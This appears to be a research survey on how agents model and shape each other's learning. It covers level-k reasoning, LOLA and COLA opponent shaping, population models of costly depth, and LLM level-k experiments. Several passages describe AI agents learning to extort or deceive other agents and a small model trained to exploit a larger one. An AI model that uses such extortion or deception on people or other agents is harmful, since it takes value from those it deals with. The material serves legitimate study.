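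The battle of the sexes rewards two players for choosing the same option, but each prefers a different one. Two level-0 players or two level-1 players fail to coordinate. Players of different levels do well together, and level 1 earns the most when its partner is at a higher level. Two level-2 players also succeed, because one comes to believe its partner is at level 0 and the other comes to believe its partner is at level 1, so they act like players of different levels. Levels 3 and 4 have no further advantage, and the population settles at about one third level 1 and two thirds level 2.

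Most populations play both kinds of game. Devaine and colleagues varied the share of cooperative encounters and found that, above a threshold, level 4 no longer dominates and shallower types make up most of the population. The threshold is lower when each pair plays longer. Adding reinforcement learners and players who always use the equilibrium strategy changed the results little, except in very short games.

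LOLA agents in the Tandem game have the same problem as the two level-1 players, because each assumes the other will adapt. Level-2 players avoid it by settling on different beliefs about each other. An order-2 agent can't do this because it always assumes the other agent is order 1.

### Why the fourth level adds nothing in rock-paper-scissors

De Weerd and colleagues matched agents with opponents one level below them in 500 repetitions of 20 rounds each. Each agent has a learning speed between 0 and 1, which sets how much weight it gives the latest round. It also tracks how well each of its levels has predicted the opponent, and it switches to a lower level when that works just as well. A level-3 agent beat a level-2 agent only narrowly. When level 4 played level 3, the agent with the higher learning speed usually won.

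Level 3 still won only narrowly, and level 4 still gained nothing, when De Weerd and colleagues added a game with five actions, each beaten by exactly one other. They added it because the small number of actions in rock-paper-scissors could have limited the gains. There, the best reply to rock is paper, to paper is scissors, and to scissors is rock, so the third step returns to the start. In the five-action game, returning takes five steps.

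A more likely reason is that the deeper levels add almost no information. The even-numbered levels all store beliefs about the opponent's moves and learn from those moves, while the odd-numbered levels do the same for the agent's own moves. At a learning speed of 0.6, the difference between level-0 and level-2 beliefs shrinks to 40% of its previous size each round, so about 1% is left after five rounds. The odd-numbered levels converge in the same way. A higher level therefore adds little more than another best reply to beliefs the agent already has.

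Devaine and colleagues' agents kept gaining from depth in a game with only two actions. De Weerd and colleagues found the same pattern in matches of 20, 50 and 100 rounds, so short matches alone probably don't explain the difference between the studies. The agents' methods of inference are a more likely explanation. De Weerd and colleagues' agents assume that the opponent learns at their own speed, while Devaine and colleagues' agents use Bayesian inference to estimate the opponent's hidden beliefs. If this explains the difference, better inference could extend the range in which depth helps in contests, and cheaper computation might make better inference possible.

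### Larger and changing games

These games are small, and a supporter of the cost view can reply that depth would help in richer ones. Cooperation in the iterated prisoner's dilemma takes only a simple rule, whereas agents that also have to divide the gains have more to compete over. In the Ultimatum game that Willi and colleagues used, player 1 offers either an even split of $10 or $8 for itself and $2 for player 2, who can reject the unfair offer and leave both with nothing. Every method reached the unfair split at low look-ahead rates, and only COLA reliably reached the fair one at a high rate. Accurate mutual awareness moved $3 from player 1 to player 2 without changing the total, so only player 2 gained.

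Rock-paper-scissors is also an artificial contest, but the same pattern appears in trading, where both sides can gain. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2014), in *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind*, simulated agents that trade with each other. Level-1 agents made better trades than level-0 agents, and level-2 agents did better still because they considered the offers competitors might make. Levels above 2 added less.

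Stahl considers the objection that a single fixed game is unfair to smart players, because a dumb player who always chooses the same action should lose if the game changes from one encounter to the next. He answers that a dumb player could have a fixed action for each game. With 10 games and 3 actions in each, there are $3^{10}=59{,}049$ such players, and one of them chooses the right action in every game. With infinitely many games, no finite set of fixed rules covers them all, but Stahl suggests that a dumb player could sort games into a few classes and choose well enough within each.

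His answer is weakest when new situations arrive faster than fixed rules can adapt to them. Robalino and Robson's model supports a first step towards understanding others in such a world, but it doesn't include any deeper levels.

### Predicting a learner and changing one

Results about reasoning may not carry over to learning awareness. Devaine and colleagues' players come closest to learning awareness because they model how the opponent learns, but they use the prediction only to choose the best action for the next round. Devaine and colleagues also distinguish depth in learning rules from depth in choosing actions.

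In the prisoner's dilemma, Devaine and colleagues' players defect at every level, as level-k players do above level 0. Learning agents gain 0.71 per round from the first order of learning awareness among naive learners, a gain with no counterpart in the reasoning models. Devaine and colleagues' finding that extra depth stops helping after about two levels in many games therefore doesn't show where learning agents would stop. The direct evidence that they stop at order 1 is still Foerster and colleagues' single comparison.

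## The view that learning agents need not climb order by order

Two agents might learn to shape each other without either adding an order to its model. They could solve directly for a pair of learning rules that are correct about each other, which is what infinitely many orders would give if they converged. Or they could train against many different opponents until they adapt to whomever they meet, so that ordinary training produces the shaping. In both cases the computation needed for one more order matters little, and cheaper computation would have its effect elsewhere.

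### Two updates that are correct about each other

In higher-order LOLA, each agent's update is a gradient taken against the other agent's update of the order below. Suppose that beyond some order the updates stop changing. Each agent then takes its gradient against the update that the other really makes, and the two updates satisfy a pair of equations in which no order appears:

$$f_1=\alpha\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1(\theta^1,\;\theta^2+f_2),\qquad f_2=\alpha\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1+f_1,\;\theta^2)$$

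Here $f_1$ and $f_2$ are functions of both agents' parameters, and $\alpha$ is the look-ahead rate. Willi and colleagues call such a pair consistent. They prove that the limit of higher-order LOLA is consistent if the updates and their derivatives converge.

The Tandem game shows why the updates may not converge. Each agent's update depends only on the total $x+y$, and falls by some amount $b$ when the total rises by one. An agent that expects the other to subtract $b$ for every unit it adds expects the total to rise by only $1-b$. Its own update therefore falls by $2\alpha(1-b)^2$ per unit, which is the value of $b$ for the next order. The table starts from the naive learner and repeats this step.

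| Order | $b$ at a rate of 0.1 | $b$ at a rate of 0.3 | $b$ at a rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 1 |
| Limit | 0.15 | 0.30 | none |

At a learning rate of 0.5, a naive learner subtracts exactly what the other agent adds. An order-1 agent therefore predicts that nothing it does will change the total, and does not react to it. An order-2 agent accounts for this and reacts as strongly as a naive learner, and higher orders alternate between these two responses forever. In this game, the orders converge only at rates below 3/8. Willi and colleagues' measurements fit this threshold. At a rate of 0.3, the mismatch between each agent's update and the correct one falls from 2.61 for LOLA to 0.66 at order 6, while at 0.5 it stays between 12 and 15.

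At a rate of 1, $b$ equals 2 at every order, but the constant part of the update grows from 2 to 6 to 14. A consistent update exists with the same $b$ and a constant part of −2. Each further order doubles the distance from that update, so going to higher orders can lead away from a consistent solution even when one exists.

### Learning the solution directly

COLA trains two neural networks to represent $f_1$ and $f_2$ directly, without working through the orders one by one. Willi and colleagues draw random pairs of parameters, measure how far apart the two sides of each equation are, and adjust the networks to shrink the gap. The gap already contains one gradient, and adjusting the networks takes one more differentiation, so COLA needs only second derivatives, as LOLA does.

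The benefit appears when agents look far ahead. In the Hamiltonian game, agent 1 gets $-xy$ and agent 2 gets $xy$, and the equilibrium is at zero for both. Willi and colleagues prove that LOLA moves away from zero at every step if the look-ahead rate is above 1, while linear consistent updates move toward zero whatever the rate, and faster when it is higher. By their formulas, a step at a rate of 2 multiplies the distance from zero by about 7.3 for LOLA and by about 0.25 for the consistent updates. In matching pennies at a rate of 10, the mismatch was 0.06 for LOLA, 6.56 for order-4 LOLA and 0.002 for COLA. COLA converged, while LOLA mostly did not.

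The recursion can be more accurate than COLA where it converges. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma at a rate of 0.03, the mismatch was 0.16 for COLA and less than a millionth for the recursion at order 4. At a rate of 1, it was about 1 for COLA and 381 for the recursion at order 4, so COLA was far more accurate but still had not solved the equations.

Agents that predict each other's updates exactly can also end up worse off than naive learners. In the Tandem game at a learning rate of 1, the consistent value of $b$ must satisfy $b=2(1-b)^2$, which has the solutions ½ and 2. Two naive learners that start at one half each are at a stable fixed point, so they stay there and each get 0. From the same start, consistent agents with $b=½$ both add one half and stop at a total of 2, where each gets −2. With $b=2$, both subtract 4 and get −56, and the next step takes them further from the fixed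 point. Willi and colleagues prove more generally that, at any learning rate, no linear consistent pair of updates can stay at more than one of this game's infinitely many stable fixed points.

The equations have two solutions, which raises a further difficulty. COLA trains both agents' update functions together, and Willi and colleagues found that separate training runs reached nearly the same solution. Two companies that each trained their own networks would have to reach the same solution for their agents to be right about each other, and the equations do not determine which one.

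COLA also needs each agent's exact parameters and payoffs, and its networks take all the parameters as input. There are two parameters in the Tandem game and ten in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, but there would be thousands or more if the agents were neural networks. Training on the Tandem game and similar two-parameter games already took 120,000 steps. Cheaper computation would extend the method to somewhat larger games, but it would not reveal the parameters of someone else's agent.

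### Agents that predict themselves

A theoretical version of the same idea does not need known parameters. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) replace the tower of models with a single prediction. Their agent assigns probabilities to whole "universes", each a complete description of how the world develops, including the agent itself, the other agents and how they learn. It updates these probabilities as it observes the world, and it predicts its own actions along with everything else.

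An agent's predictions converge to the truth if the true universe is among those it considers possible, a condition called a grain of truth. Two agents that meet this condition predict each other consistently, which Meulemans and colleagues describe as infinite-order theory of mind. The condition is hard to meet because each agent's list of possibilities must include an agent as complex as itself, which has a similar list. Meulemans and colleagues meet it with reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about programs that may consult the oracle. No computer can implement such an oracle in full, however cheap computation becomes.

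An agent that predicts itself can also cooperate for a reason unrelated to shaping. Suppose two copies of one program play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of its copy's choice expects both to cooperate if it cooperates and both to defect if it defects, so it cooperates. This reasoning is invalid in standard game theory because neither choice causes the other. The case is plausible for AI agents built on the same model, and this cooperation would not depend on either agent's order of learning awareness.

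### Extortion that turns into cooperation

The in-context route rests on an explanation of how shaping leads to cooperation. If we add 2 to every payoff in Foerster and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Suppose one player always defects after the other defects, and cooperates five times in seven after the other cooperates. Ignoring discounting, the other player loses 1 each time it cooperates and gains about 1.43 on average in the next round. Its best reply is to always cooperate, which earns it 0.43 per round while the first player earns 1.29. This is extortion, but the victim still does better than the 0 it would get from mutual defection.

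Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, studied agents that remember many successive games with the same partner and can therefore see it change. These agents update their parameters only after the whole sequence, while naive learners remember one game and update after each batch of games. The learning-aware agents learned to extort the naive ones, even when they began by always defecting. Two of these extortioners, then trained against each other, both became cooperative because each shaped the other towards cooperating more.

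Meulemans and colleagues' learning rule uses no higher derivatives and no knowledge of the partner's parameters. Its main correction accounts for games played in batches. If a naive learner updates from 100 parallel games, one cooperative move in one game affects only about a hundredth of the update, but the updated behaviour appears in all 100 games that follow. The rule weights the payoffs to reflect this difference. M-FOS gives the current game too much weight, and when the researchers trained the same network with the M-FOS rule, the whole group ended up defecting.

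Cooperation also depended on who else was in the group. In a mixed group, learning-aware agents left mutual defection by learning to extort the naive learners, then moved from extortion to cooperation because they also faced each other. A group of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. No agent in such a group updates until the sequence is over, so none of them sees another learn. If cheap computation made every agent learning-aware in this way, there would be no naive learners left to start the move toward cooperation.

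In the same paper, extra computation could make LOLA agents worse off while their order stayed at 1. A LOLA agent can imagine its opponent taking several naive learning steps instead of one. With few imagined steps, two LOLA agents learned to cooperate in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. With many, the imagined opponent had moved far from the real one, so each agent learned to extort a naive learner it was not facing. Both kept trying to extort and ended with low payoffs. Adding the ordinary gradient against the real opponent improved the result.

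### Adapting within a single game

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removes the division into naive and learning-aware agents. Its agents are small recurrent networks that play the iterated prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds and see the whole history of the current game. A learning agent plays half of its games against another learning agent and the other half against a fixed strategy, defined by five cooperation probabilities drawn at random. The agent is not told which kind of opponent it has.

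Weis and colleagues trained agents with two methods. The first was standard reinforcement learning, in which each agent treats the others as part of its environment. The second, Predictive Policy Improvement, is a practical approximation of the self-predicting agents described above. A network learns to predict the next action, observation and reward. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and shifts its choice slightly towards the action that did better in simulation. The network then trains on the resulting games. With both methods, the agents ended up cooperating on average across 10 random seeds.

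To explain this result, Weis and colleagues took the training apart.

1. They trained an agent against fixed strategies only. It learned to work out its opponent's strategy during the game and move towards the best reply, with its weights unchanged.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it by steering how it adapted within the game.
3. They trained two such extortioners against each other. Each made the other more cooperative during a game, training reinforced the change, and both ended up cooperating.

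Each agent is thus a naive learner within a game, where it adapts to its opponent, but it is learning-aware across games, because training adjusts its weights to exploit how others adapt. No agent contains a model of another agent's learning rule. How deeply an agent models the others can't be given as a single number, because the order an observer would assign depends on the timescale.

Two further experiments support this account, and agents learned to defect in both. In one, they trained only against each other, without the fixed strategies. In the other, they received either the opponent's five probabilities at the start of the game or a signal that the opponent was a learner. An agent that knows it faces a learner can keep a separate way of playing against learners, so other learners can no longer shape its behaviour through its skill at adapting to fixed strategies. Better information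 about the opponent removed the cooperation, which counts against the expectation that more capable modelling brings better outcomes.

The evidence comes from one game and networks with 128 hidden units. Weis and colleagues used the best training settings they found for each stage of the standard method, so cooperation may be less common under other settings. The fixed length of 100 rounds is a bigger concern. In a game with a known end, the same backward reasoning as in the centipede game leads both players to defect from the first round. Weis and colleagues say that 100 rounds are enough to approximate an endless game for networks as small as theirs. A larger network might learn to exploit the ending, in which case cheaper computation could undo the cooperation.

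### Who trains last

The second stage of Weis and colleagues' analysis suggests that the hierarchy may return in another form. The frozen agent adapted skilfully during each game, but the agent that trained after it learned how it adapted and took the larger share. With the standard training method, the newcomer earned about 1.25 per round, more than the 1 that two cooperators each get. With Predictive Policy Improvement it earned about 0.9, which is more than mutual defection gives but less than it would get from a partner that already cooperated.

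Training against a frozen opponent is easier than training against one that keeps learning. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes challengers trained against a frozen version of Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Because a frozen Solly is a fixed environment, the challengers needed only a compact network. Their reward fell to about 0.25 units against later versions of Solly, so more training also helps Solly. In *FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark built on fighting games, training against many opponents made agents harder to beat, but a challenger trained against a frozen agent eventually won more than half of its matches, whichever method had produced that agent.

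A small model can learn to exploit a much larger one. Piche and colleagues trained a model with only 7 billion parameters against GPT-OSS-120B, and it began to exploit its opponent after roughly 50 training steps. The same thing happened against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model. Both opponents played with low reasoning effort, so the result doesn't show how they would have done with more. But the 7-billion-parameter model gained its advantage by training later, without modelling its opponent more deeply.

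Cheaper computation affects this contest more directly than it affects the order of learning awareness. Each further order needs a higher derivative, whereas retraining against an opponent's latest version is the same kind of task each time. Suppose retraining costs the equivalent of 1,000 points of payoff, an invented figure, and brings 0.25 more per round, as in the comparison of 1.25 with 1. It then recovers its cost after 4,000 rounds, or after 400 if the cost falls tenfold. The rate of retraining that is worthwhile therefore rises in proportion to the fall in cost, while in the earlier cost example a tenfold cut added only one to three levels of depth.

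Challengers also usually have no copy of someone else's agent to practise against, and M-FOS would face the same obstacle outside simulations. GPT-OSS-120B is an exception because its weights are public.

### Whether extortion lasts

An extortioner keeps its advantage only while its opponent isn't learning. In Weis and colleagues' third stage, both agents kept training, and the pressure they put on each other led to cooperation, as it had for the learning-aware agents in the 2024 experiments. If cheaper computation lets both sides retrain often, their situation becomes more like that third stage. An opponent can also be safe from extortion without further training, as Piche and colleagues' Advantage Alignment agents were.

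Cooperation is a less certain outcome than the main results suggest. With the standard training method, pairs of extortioners at first moved towards cooperation, but with some random seeds they later fell back into defection. Weis and colleagues, who ran only five seeds, attribute this to unstable training. The LOLA agents with many imagined steps never got past mutual extortion, because their training gave too little weight to the opponent they actually faced.

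How fast each side learns may matter as much as whether it learns at all. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) studies a population of gradient learners whose moves depend on what the partner did last. None of them anticipates another's learning, yet differences in learning rate alone can determine whether the population ends in unconditional defection or in stable, nearly optimal cooperation. Weis and colleagues tested learning-aware agents with one side frozen and with both sides training on equal terms, but they did not test a pair in which both sides keep learning and one has enough compute for ten times as much training as the other.

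## What a lower cost does to the mix of levels in a population

When computation gets cheaper for one agent, it usually gets cheaper for its opponents too. An agent that weighs the next level against its cost will then go deeper or stay where it is. In a population, though, the value of the next level depends on how many others have already reached it, so cheaper computation can make every agent more willing to think without making the population any deeper.

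### Conlisk's result

Conlisk's *Costly Predation and the Distribution of Competence* (2001) models a population whose members prey on one another and bear a cost for their skill at it. The game is symmetric and zero-sum, so all players choose from the same levels of competence and one player's win is the other's loss. In a mixed equilibrium, several levels coexist because they earn the same after costs. Conlisk found that raising the cost of one or more of these levels does not change the fraction of the population at those levels.

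Raising the cost of a level need not reduce its share of players. If the cost of level 2 rises, its players have to win more often to keep up with everyone else. They can do so only if the levels they beat become more common or the levels that beat them become rarer, so the shares of the other levels change instead.

### A short derivation

Let $A_{ij}$ be what a level-$i$ player wins from a level-$j$ player. In a symmetric zero-sum game $A_{ij}=-A_{ji}$, so a population's average winnings $p\cdot Ap$ are zero for any mix of levels $p$. Let $p$ be the equilibrium mix when the levels cost $c$, and $p'$ the equilibrium mix when they cost $c'$. In each equilibrium, no other mix would do better:

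$$p\cdot Ap-p\cdot c\;\ge\;p'\cdot Ap-p'\cdot c,\qquad p'\cdot Ap'-p'\cdot c'\;\ge\;p\cdot Ap'-p\cdot c'$$

When we add the two inequalities, all the winnings cancel, because $p'\cdot Ap=-p\cdot Ap'$. This leaves

$$(p'-p)\cdot(c'-c)\le 0$$

If the same levels are in use before and after, both inequalities are equalities, because all levels in use earn the same, and so the product is zero. If only one level's cost has changed, its share therefore stays the same, which is Conlisk's result for a single level.

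Suppose the costs of all levels fall in the same proportion. The inequality then implies that the population's average cost, calculated from the old cost of each level, cannot fall. It stays the same if the same levels remain in use. If level $k$ costs $kx$ for some amount $x$, this average is proportional to average depth, so the reduction cannot lower average depth and can raise it only by changing which levels are in use.

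### Three levels that beat one another in a circle

Suppose there are three levels. Level 1 beats level 0, level 2 beats level 1, and level 0 beats level 2, as in rock-paper-scissors. A win pays 1 and a loss −1. If level 1 costs $a$ and level 2 costs $b$, the three levels earn the same when their shares are

$$p_0=\frac{1+a-b}{3},\qquad p_1=\frac{1+b}{3},\qquad p_2=\frac{1-a}{3}$$

The shares of levels 1 and 2 each depend only on the cost of the other level.

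| Cost of level 1 | Cost of level 2 | Share at level 0 | Share at level 1 | Share at level 2 | Average depth | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.233 | 0.533 | 0.233 | 1 | −0.3 |
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.323 | 0.353 | 0.323 | 1 | −0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.333 | 0.433 | 0.233 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.133 | 0.600 | 0.267 | 1.13 | −0.33 |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.313 | 0.360 | 0.327 | 1.01 | −0.03 |

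Across the first two rows, the cost falls tenfold and average depth stays at 1. The levels move towards equal shares of the population, and the players keep the whole saving. In the third row, halving the cost of level 2 alone lowers average depth from 1 to 0.9, because some level-1 players move to level 0 while level 2 keeps its share.

In the last two rows, level 2 costs four times as much as level 1, as can happen when each level multiplies the work. A tenfold price cut now lowers average depth from 1.13 to 1.01. This is consistent with the inequality, which limits spending but doesn't limit depth unless cost is proportional to depth.

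A change in the set of levels has a much larger effect. If $a=x$, $b=2x$ and $x$ is above 1, level 1 costs more than a certain win is worth, so everyone stays at level 0. At $x=0.9$, about 93% of players are at level 1, about 3% are at each of the other two levels, and average depth is 1. A small cut in $x$, from just above 1 to 0.9, therefore raises average depth from 0 to 1, and further cuts do not raise it.

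Under replicator dynamics, a population that starts away from these equilibrium shares keeps cycling around them, although its average shares over time equal the equilibrium shares.

### A ladder with no top

In the circle, a lower cost cannot add levels once all three are in use. But if a higher level always beats a lower one and there is no highest level, as in the mix that Heller and Mohlin construct, a lower cost spreads the population over more levels. Two neighbouring levels then earn the same only if their combined share of the population equals the cost $x$ of moving up one level. Cutting $x$ from 0.3 to 0.03 widens the range from levels 0–6 to levels 0–66 and raises the average depth from 3 to 33.

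Here the lower cost leaves players slightly worse off, because their average payoff falls from −0.90 to −0.99. At the lower cost, 99% of the population is above level 0, so a level-0 player gets −0.99 on average, and in equilibrium every other level earns the same after costs. Heller and Mohlin give a similar example in which everyone's payoff ends up arbitrarily close to −1, the worst payoff in the game without costs. Contests where the highest spender wins a prize are similar, because the contenders' total spending can equal the value of the prize on average.

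The disagreement over whether cheap computation raises the levels in a population is therefore partly about which of these games is the better model. De Weerd and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors players gained nothing from a fourth level even when using it carried no penalty, so cheaper computation could not bring that level into use. Devaine and colleagues' hide-and-seek players kept winning by going deeper up to level 4, the highest tested, a result closer to the ladder.

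### Games in which both sides can gain

Researchers mostly study opponent shaping in games like the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where both players can gain. The winnings in the derivation then no longer cancel, and what remains is

$$(p'-p)\cdot(c'-c)\;\le\;(p'-p)\cdot A(p'-p)$$

The right-hand side is zero in a zero-sum game. With two levels, its sign depends on whether two mixed pairs, each with one agent from each level, earn more in total than one pair of lower-level agents and one pair of higher-level agents. If they do, the right-hand side is negative whenever the mix changes, and lowering the cost of the higher level raises its share even if no new level comes into use.

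In Heller and Mohlin's version of the hawk-dove game, two doves get 1 each, two hawks get nothing, and a hawk facing a dove gets $1+g$ while the dove gets $1-l$. Two players of the same level both play dove. When levels differ, the higher-level player plays hawk and the other plays dove. Heller and Mohlin prove that several levels can coexist stably if $g$ is greater than $l$ and each extra level costs little enough.

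Let $g$ be 0.8 and $l$ be 0.2, and let level $k$ again cost $kx$. When $x$ is 0.6, one third of the population is at level 1 and the rest is at level 0. When $x$ is 0.5, half is at level 1. Level 2 is not worth its cost in either case. Lowering the cost reduces the average payoff from 0.93 to 0.90, because level-0 players meet an exploiter more often and competition keeps level-1 players from earning more than level-0 players.

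Cheaper complexity can also help cooperation. *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (2026) considers players who follow conditional rules, including punishment, and pay a small complexity cost $d$ for doing so. If they make up a share $z$ of a population and the rest always defect, their advantage over the defectors is

$$-Bz^2+Az-(\gamma+d)$$

where $A$, $B$ and $\gamma$ depend on the payoffs of the game. For illustration, let $A$ and $B$ be 1 and $\gamma$ be 0.16. Without a complexity cost, conditional players spread once they exceed 20% of the population, and they settle at 80%. At $d=0.08$ they need 40% to get started and settle at 60%. Above 0.09, they die out from any starting point. A lower cost therefore makes it easier for conditional players to establish themselves and increases the share they finally reach. They are more complex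 than defectors but not necessarily deeper, since a simple rule like tit-for-tat is also conditional.

Cheaper deception, by contrast, can leave no stable population. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma lasts only if the gain from defecting, which is 1 with Foerster and colleagues' payoffs, is smaller than Heller and Mohlin's effective cost of deception. This is the smallest ratio, across the higher levels, of a level's cost to its chance of deceiving a lowest-level player. If the level with the smallest ratio costs 0.3 and deceives in 20% of matches, the effective cost is 1.5, and a population of cooperators at the lowest level is stable. If that level costs only 0.03, the effective cost is 0.15, and no population is stable. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population would then cycle forever between a phase in which almost everyone is naive and plays the outcome that is best for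 the pair, and a phase in which several levels coexist and play inefficiently. Average depth would depend on how long each phase lasts, which their static analysis does not address.

They also show that if the payoffs of rock-paper-scissors change slightly, so that no two outcomes tie, the game is no longer zero-sum and the stable mix of levels disappears.

### Costs that shape what agents want

Evolution can also act on agents' preferences, and the cost of computation affects which preferences survive. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* examines a game in which each player's action helps or harms the other. Some players commit to a fixed action. Others compute their best reply to the opponent, using a utility function that may give the opponent's payoff a positive weight (altruism) or a negative one (spite).

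When computation is free, several kinds of player can persist, but none can reliably drive out every newcomer. If working out a best reply has any cost, however small, the only evolutionarily stable strategy is a fixed action, because a player that calculates gains nothing over one that already plays the game's ordinary equilibrium action. Cutting the cost a thousandfold would not change this as long as some cost remained.

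The result changes when agents play two games and lose some payoff for every game-specific number their strategy stores. In the paper's simulations, populations with no such penalty usually ended up playing the ordinary equilibrium in each game, with nearly the lowest total payoff. A high enough penalty led them to a single altruistic or spiteful rule for both games, which gave either the highest total payoff or nearly the lowest, depending on how often they played each game. At some intermediate penalties, the population oscillated between the single rule and separate actions for the two games.

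These preferences are not orders of learning awareness, and the paper assumes that players know one another's strategies. Even so, its results give reason to doubt that cheaper computation would move all populations in the same direction. The paper also cites simulations by van Veelen and García in which cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma became rarer as the penalty for complexity increased.

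### Who selects AI agents

Replicator dynamics can describe imitation as well as reproduction. In the version Heller and Mohlin describe, a newcomer picks a mentor from the population, with probability proportional to the mentor's success, and copies the mentor's type. To apply the model to AI agents, we need to know what would serve as the mentor.

*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* suggests that reinforcement learning works much like evolution, because training strengthens behaviour that earns more reward, much as evolution makes successful types more common. Training also often penalises complex strategies, and neural networks may already have a bias towards simple functions. A falling price of computation does not directly reduce either pressure, because the developer sets the penalty and the bias comes from the network and the way it learns.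 Agents trained under a fixed penalty could therefore stay simple however cheap computation became.

Outside training, customers and developers decide which agents spread. They may choose a model because it writes good code or answers questions well, and care little about its skill at influencing other agents. In that case, depth could rise or fall as a side effect of their choices, and neither the derivation nor the invasion arithmetic for LOLA would predict the change.

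Heller and Mohlin suggest interpreting the cost of a level as what an agent loses on ordinary problems by putting effort into learning to deceive. Cheaper computation makes it easier both to solve ordinary problems and to learn to deceive, so this cost may not fall. It could even rise if the ordinary problems became more rewarding.

### Who pays for the computation

In these models, the cost of a player's depth is subtracted from its own payoff. With AI agents, a developer usually pays for training and a customer pays for each use. Suppose training an agent to shape others costs the equivalent of 1,000 points of payoff, an invented figure. That comes to 0.01 per encounter over 100,000 encounters and 0.0001 over 10 million. Training therefore costs less per encounter for a common type than for a rare one, an advantage that the models leave out. An expensive newcomer might have to become common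 before its gains covered the cost of training it.

The cost of use does not shrink in this way, because an agent that reasons at length about its opponent uses tokens in every encounter. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* reports that Cooper makes a similar distinction, arguing that start-up costs should only break ties between equally capable strategies, while the costs of each use should count in full. Higher-order methods that do their computation in training mostly have start-up costs, and agents that infer an opponent's intentions during play mostly have costs of use.

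The effect of a lower cost also depends on whether a company bears the losses when its own agents beat each other. In the ladder game, suppose that everyone is at level 0 and that one company supplies 80% of the agents. If it moves all of its agents to level 1, they win only against the other 20%, for an average gain of 0.2. The move is worthwhile at a cost of 0.03 per agent, but not at 0.3. A company that supplied every agent would gain nothing by adding depth, however low the cost. But if customers choose the level themselves and pay for it, each gains by beating all the others, including those who use the same company's agents. The company may then profit from selling depth to both sides.

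### Whether strategies can be copied

Heller and Mohlin assume that most newcomers mimic an existing type, so every type has many members. AI agents fit this assumption well when a developer runs many identical copies of its own model, but copying a competitor's agent is harder because its weights are often private. Successful types could then spread mostly because customers switch to them, while other developers try to reproduce their results by different methods.

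Heller and Mohlin also assume that players adjust their behaviour infinitely faster than the mix of types changes, so every newcomer meets a population that has already adapted to it. But learning-aware agents gain by influencing that adjustment while it happens. If developers replace their models before the agents in use have finished adapting to one another, the payoffs that agents reach after long learning, like those in the LOLA experiments, will not determine which agents spread.

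### How often deep agents meet each other

In Heller and Mohlin's model, players meet at random in a very large population. AI agents may meet copies of themselves much more often, for instance when one company runs a whole system of agents. Suppose an agent meets its own type with probability $r$ and otherwise meets someone at random. In the hawk-dove example, extra depth gives no advantage in a meeting between equals, so the mix of levels is the same as if every level cost $1/(1-r)$ times as much. If $r$ is 1/6, a cost of 0.5 has the effect of a cost of 0.6, and the share at level 1 falls from a half to a third.

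Shaping agents may benefit from meeting each other, since two LOLA agents do better together than a LOLA agent does against a naive learner. If so, frequent meetings between copies would help learning awareness spread, while still discouraging deeper awareness that only helps to beat shallower agents.

The number of independent types matters too. Heller and Mohlin note that spiteful behaviour can evolve in small populations, because a player that harms a rival improves its own relative standing. If a handful of companies supplied most agents, their agents might gain by lowering a competitor's results, even if this also lowered their own. A model with an unlimited population leaves out this incentive.

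Cooperation also depends on agents recognising one another's types. Heller and Mohlin find that when each player sees the other's type only some of the time, cooperation in games like the prisoner's dilemma is not stable, even if deception takes extreme effort. Keeping computation expensive would not protect cooperation in such a population.

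## What experiments with language-model agents show

A developer can make a language-model agent think longer by changing a setting that controls how much text the model writes before it acts. If the cost of computation limits depth, agents should reach higher levels when they get more reasoning and stop earlier when they have to pay for it. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 test parts of this prediction, but they mostly study depth of reasoning, and only a few involve agents that influence how others learn.

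### Ten levels deep, given a description of the opponent

In many games, a player's choice does not reveal how far the player reasoned. If two players divide a set of items, the best reply to any claim is to take whatever is left, and the best reply to that is the original claim, so a level-2 player makes the same claim as a level-0 player. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, therefore built four games in which every level up to at least 9 has its own action. In one, two players each request 50 to 70 points and keep what they request. Asking for exactly two less than the other player brings 24 extra points, and asking for one less brings 8. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player asks for 68, and so on down to 50 at level 10. In another, five players sit in a ring, and players at successive levels choose 20, 17,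 14, 11, 18, 15 and so on, so a model can't reach the next level by always subtracting the same number.

Four models played against opponents of levels 0 to 9. Given a description of the opponent's level, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek v4 Pro chose the correct action in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41% to 54%, but it was within one level in at least 91%. Beyond level 4 it usually stopped one level short, though the best replies it worked out were correct.

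People rarely reason this deeply. *General Social Agents* (2025) reports that Arad and Rubinstein, who devised the original game with requests from 11 to 20, best explained their human players as a mix of levels 0 to 3 and random choosers. Most of these models, by contrast, can easily work out one more best reply. If mistakes are independent, a score of 90% averaged over levels 1 to 10 corresponds to an error rate of about 2% per step, compared with the 6% and 19% that Saponara and colleagues fitted to human play.

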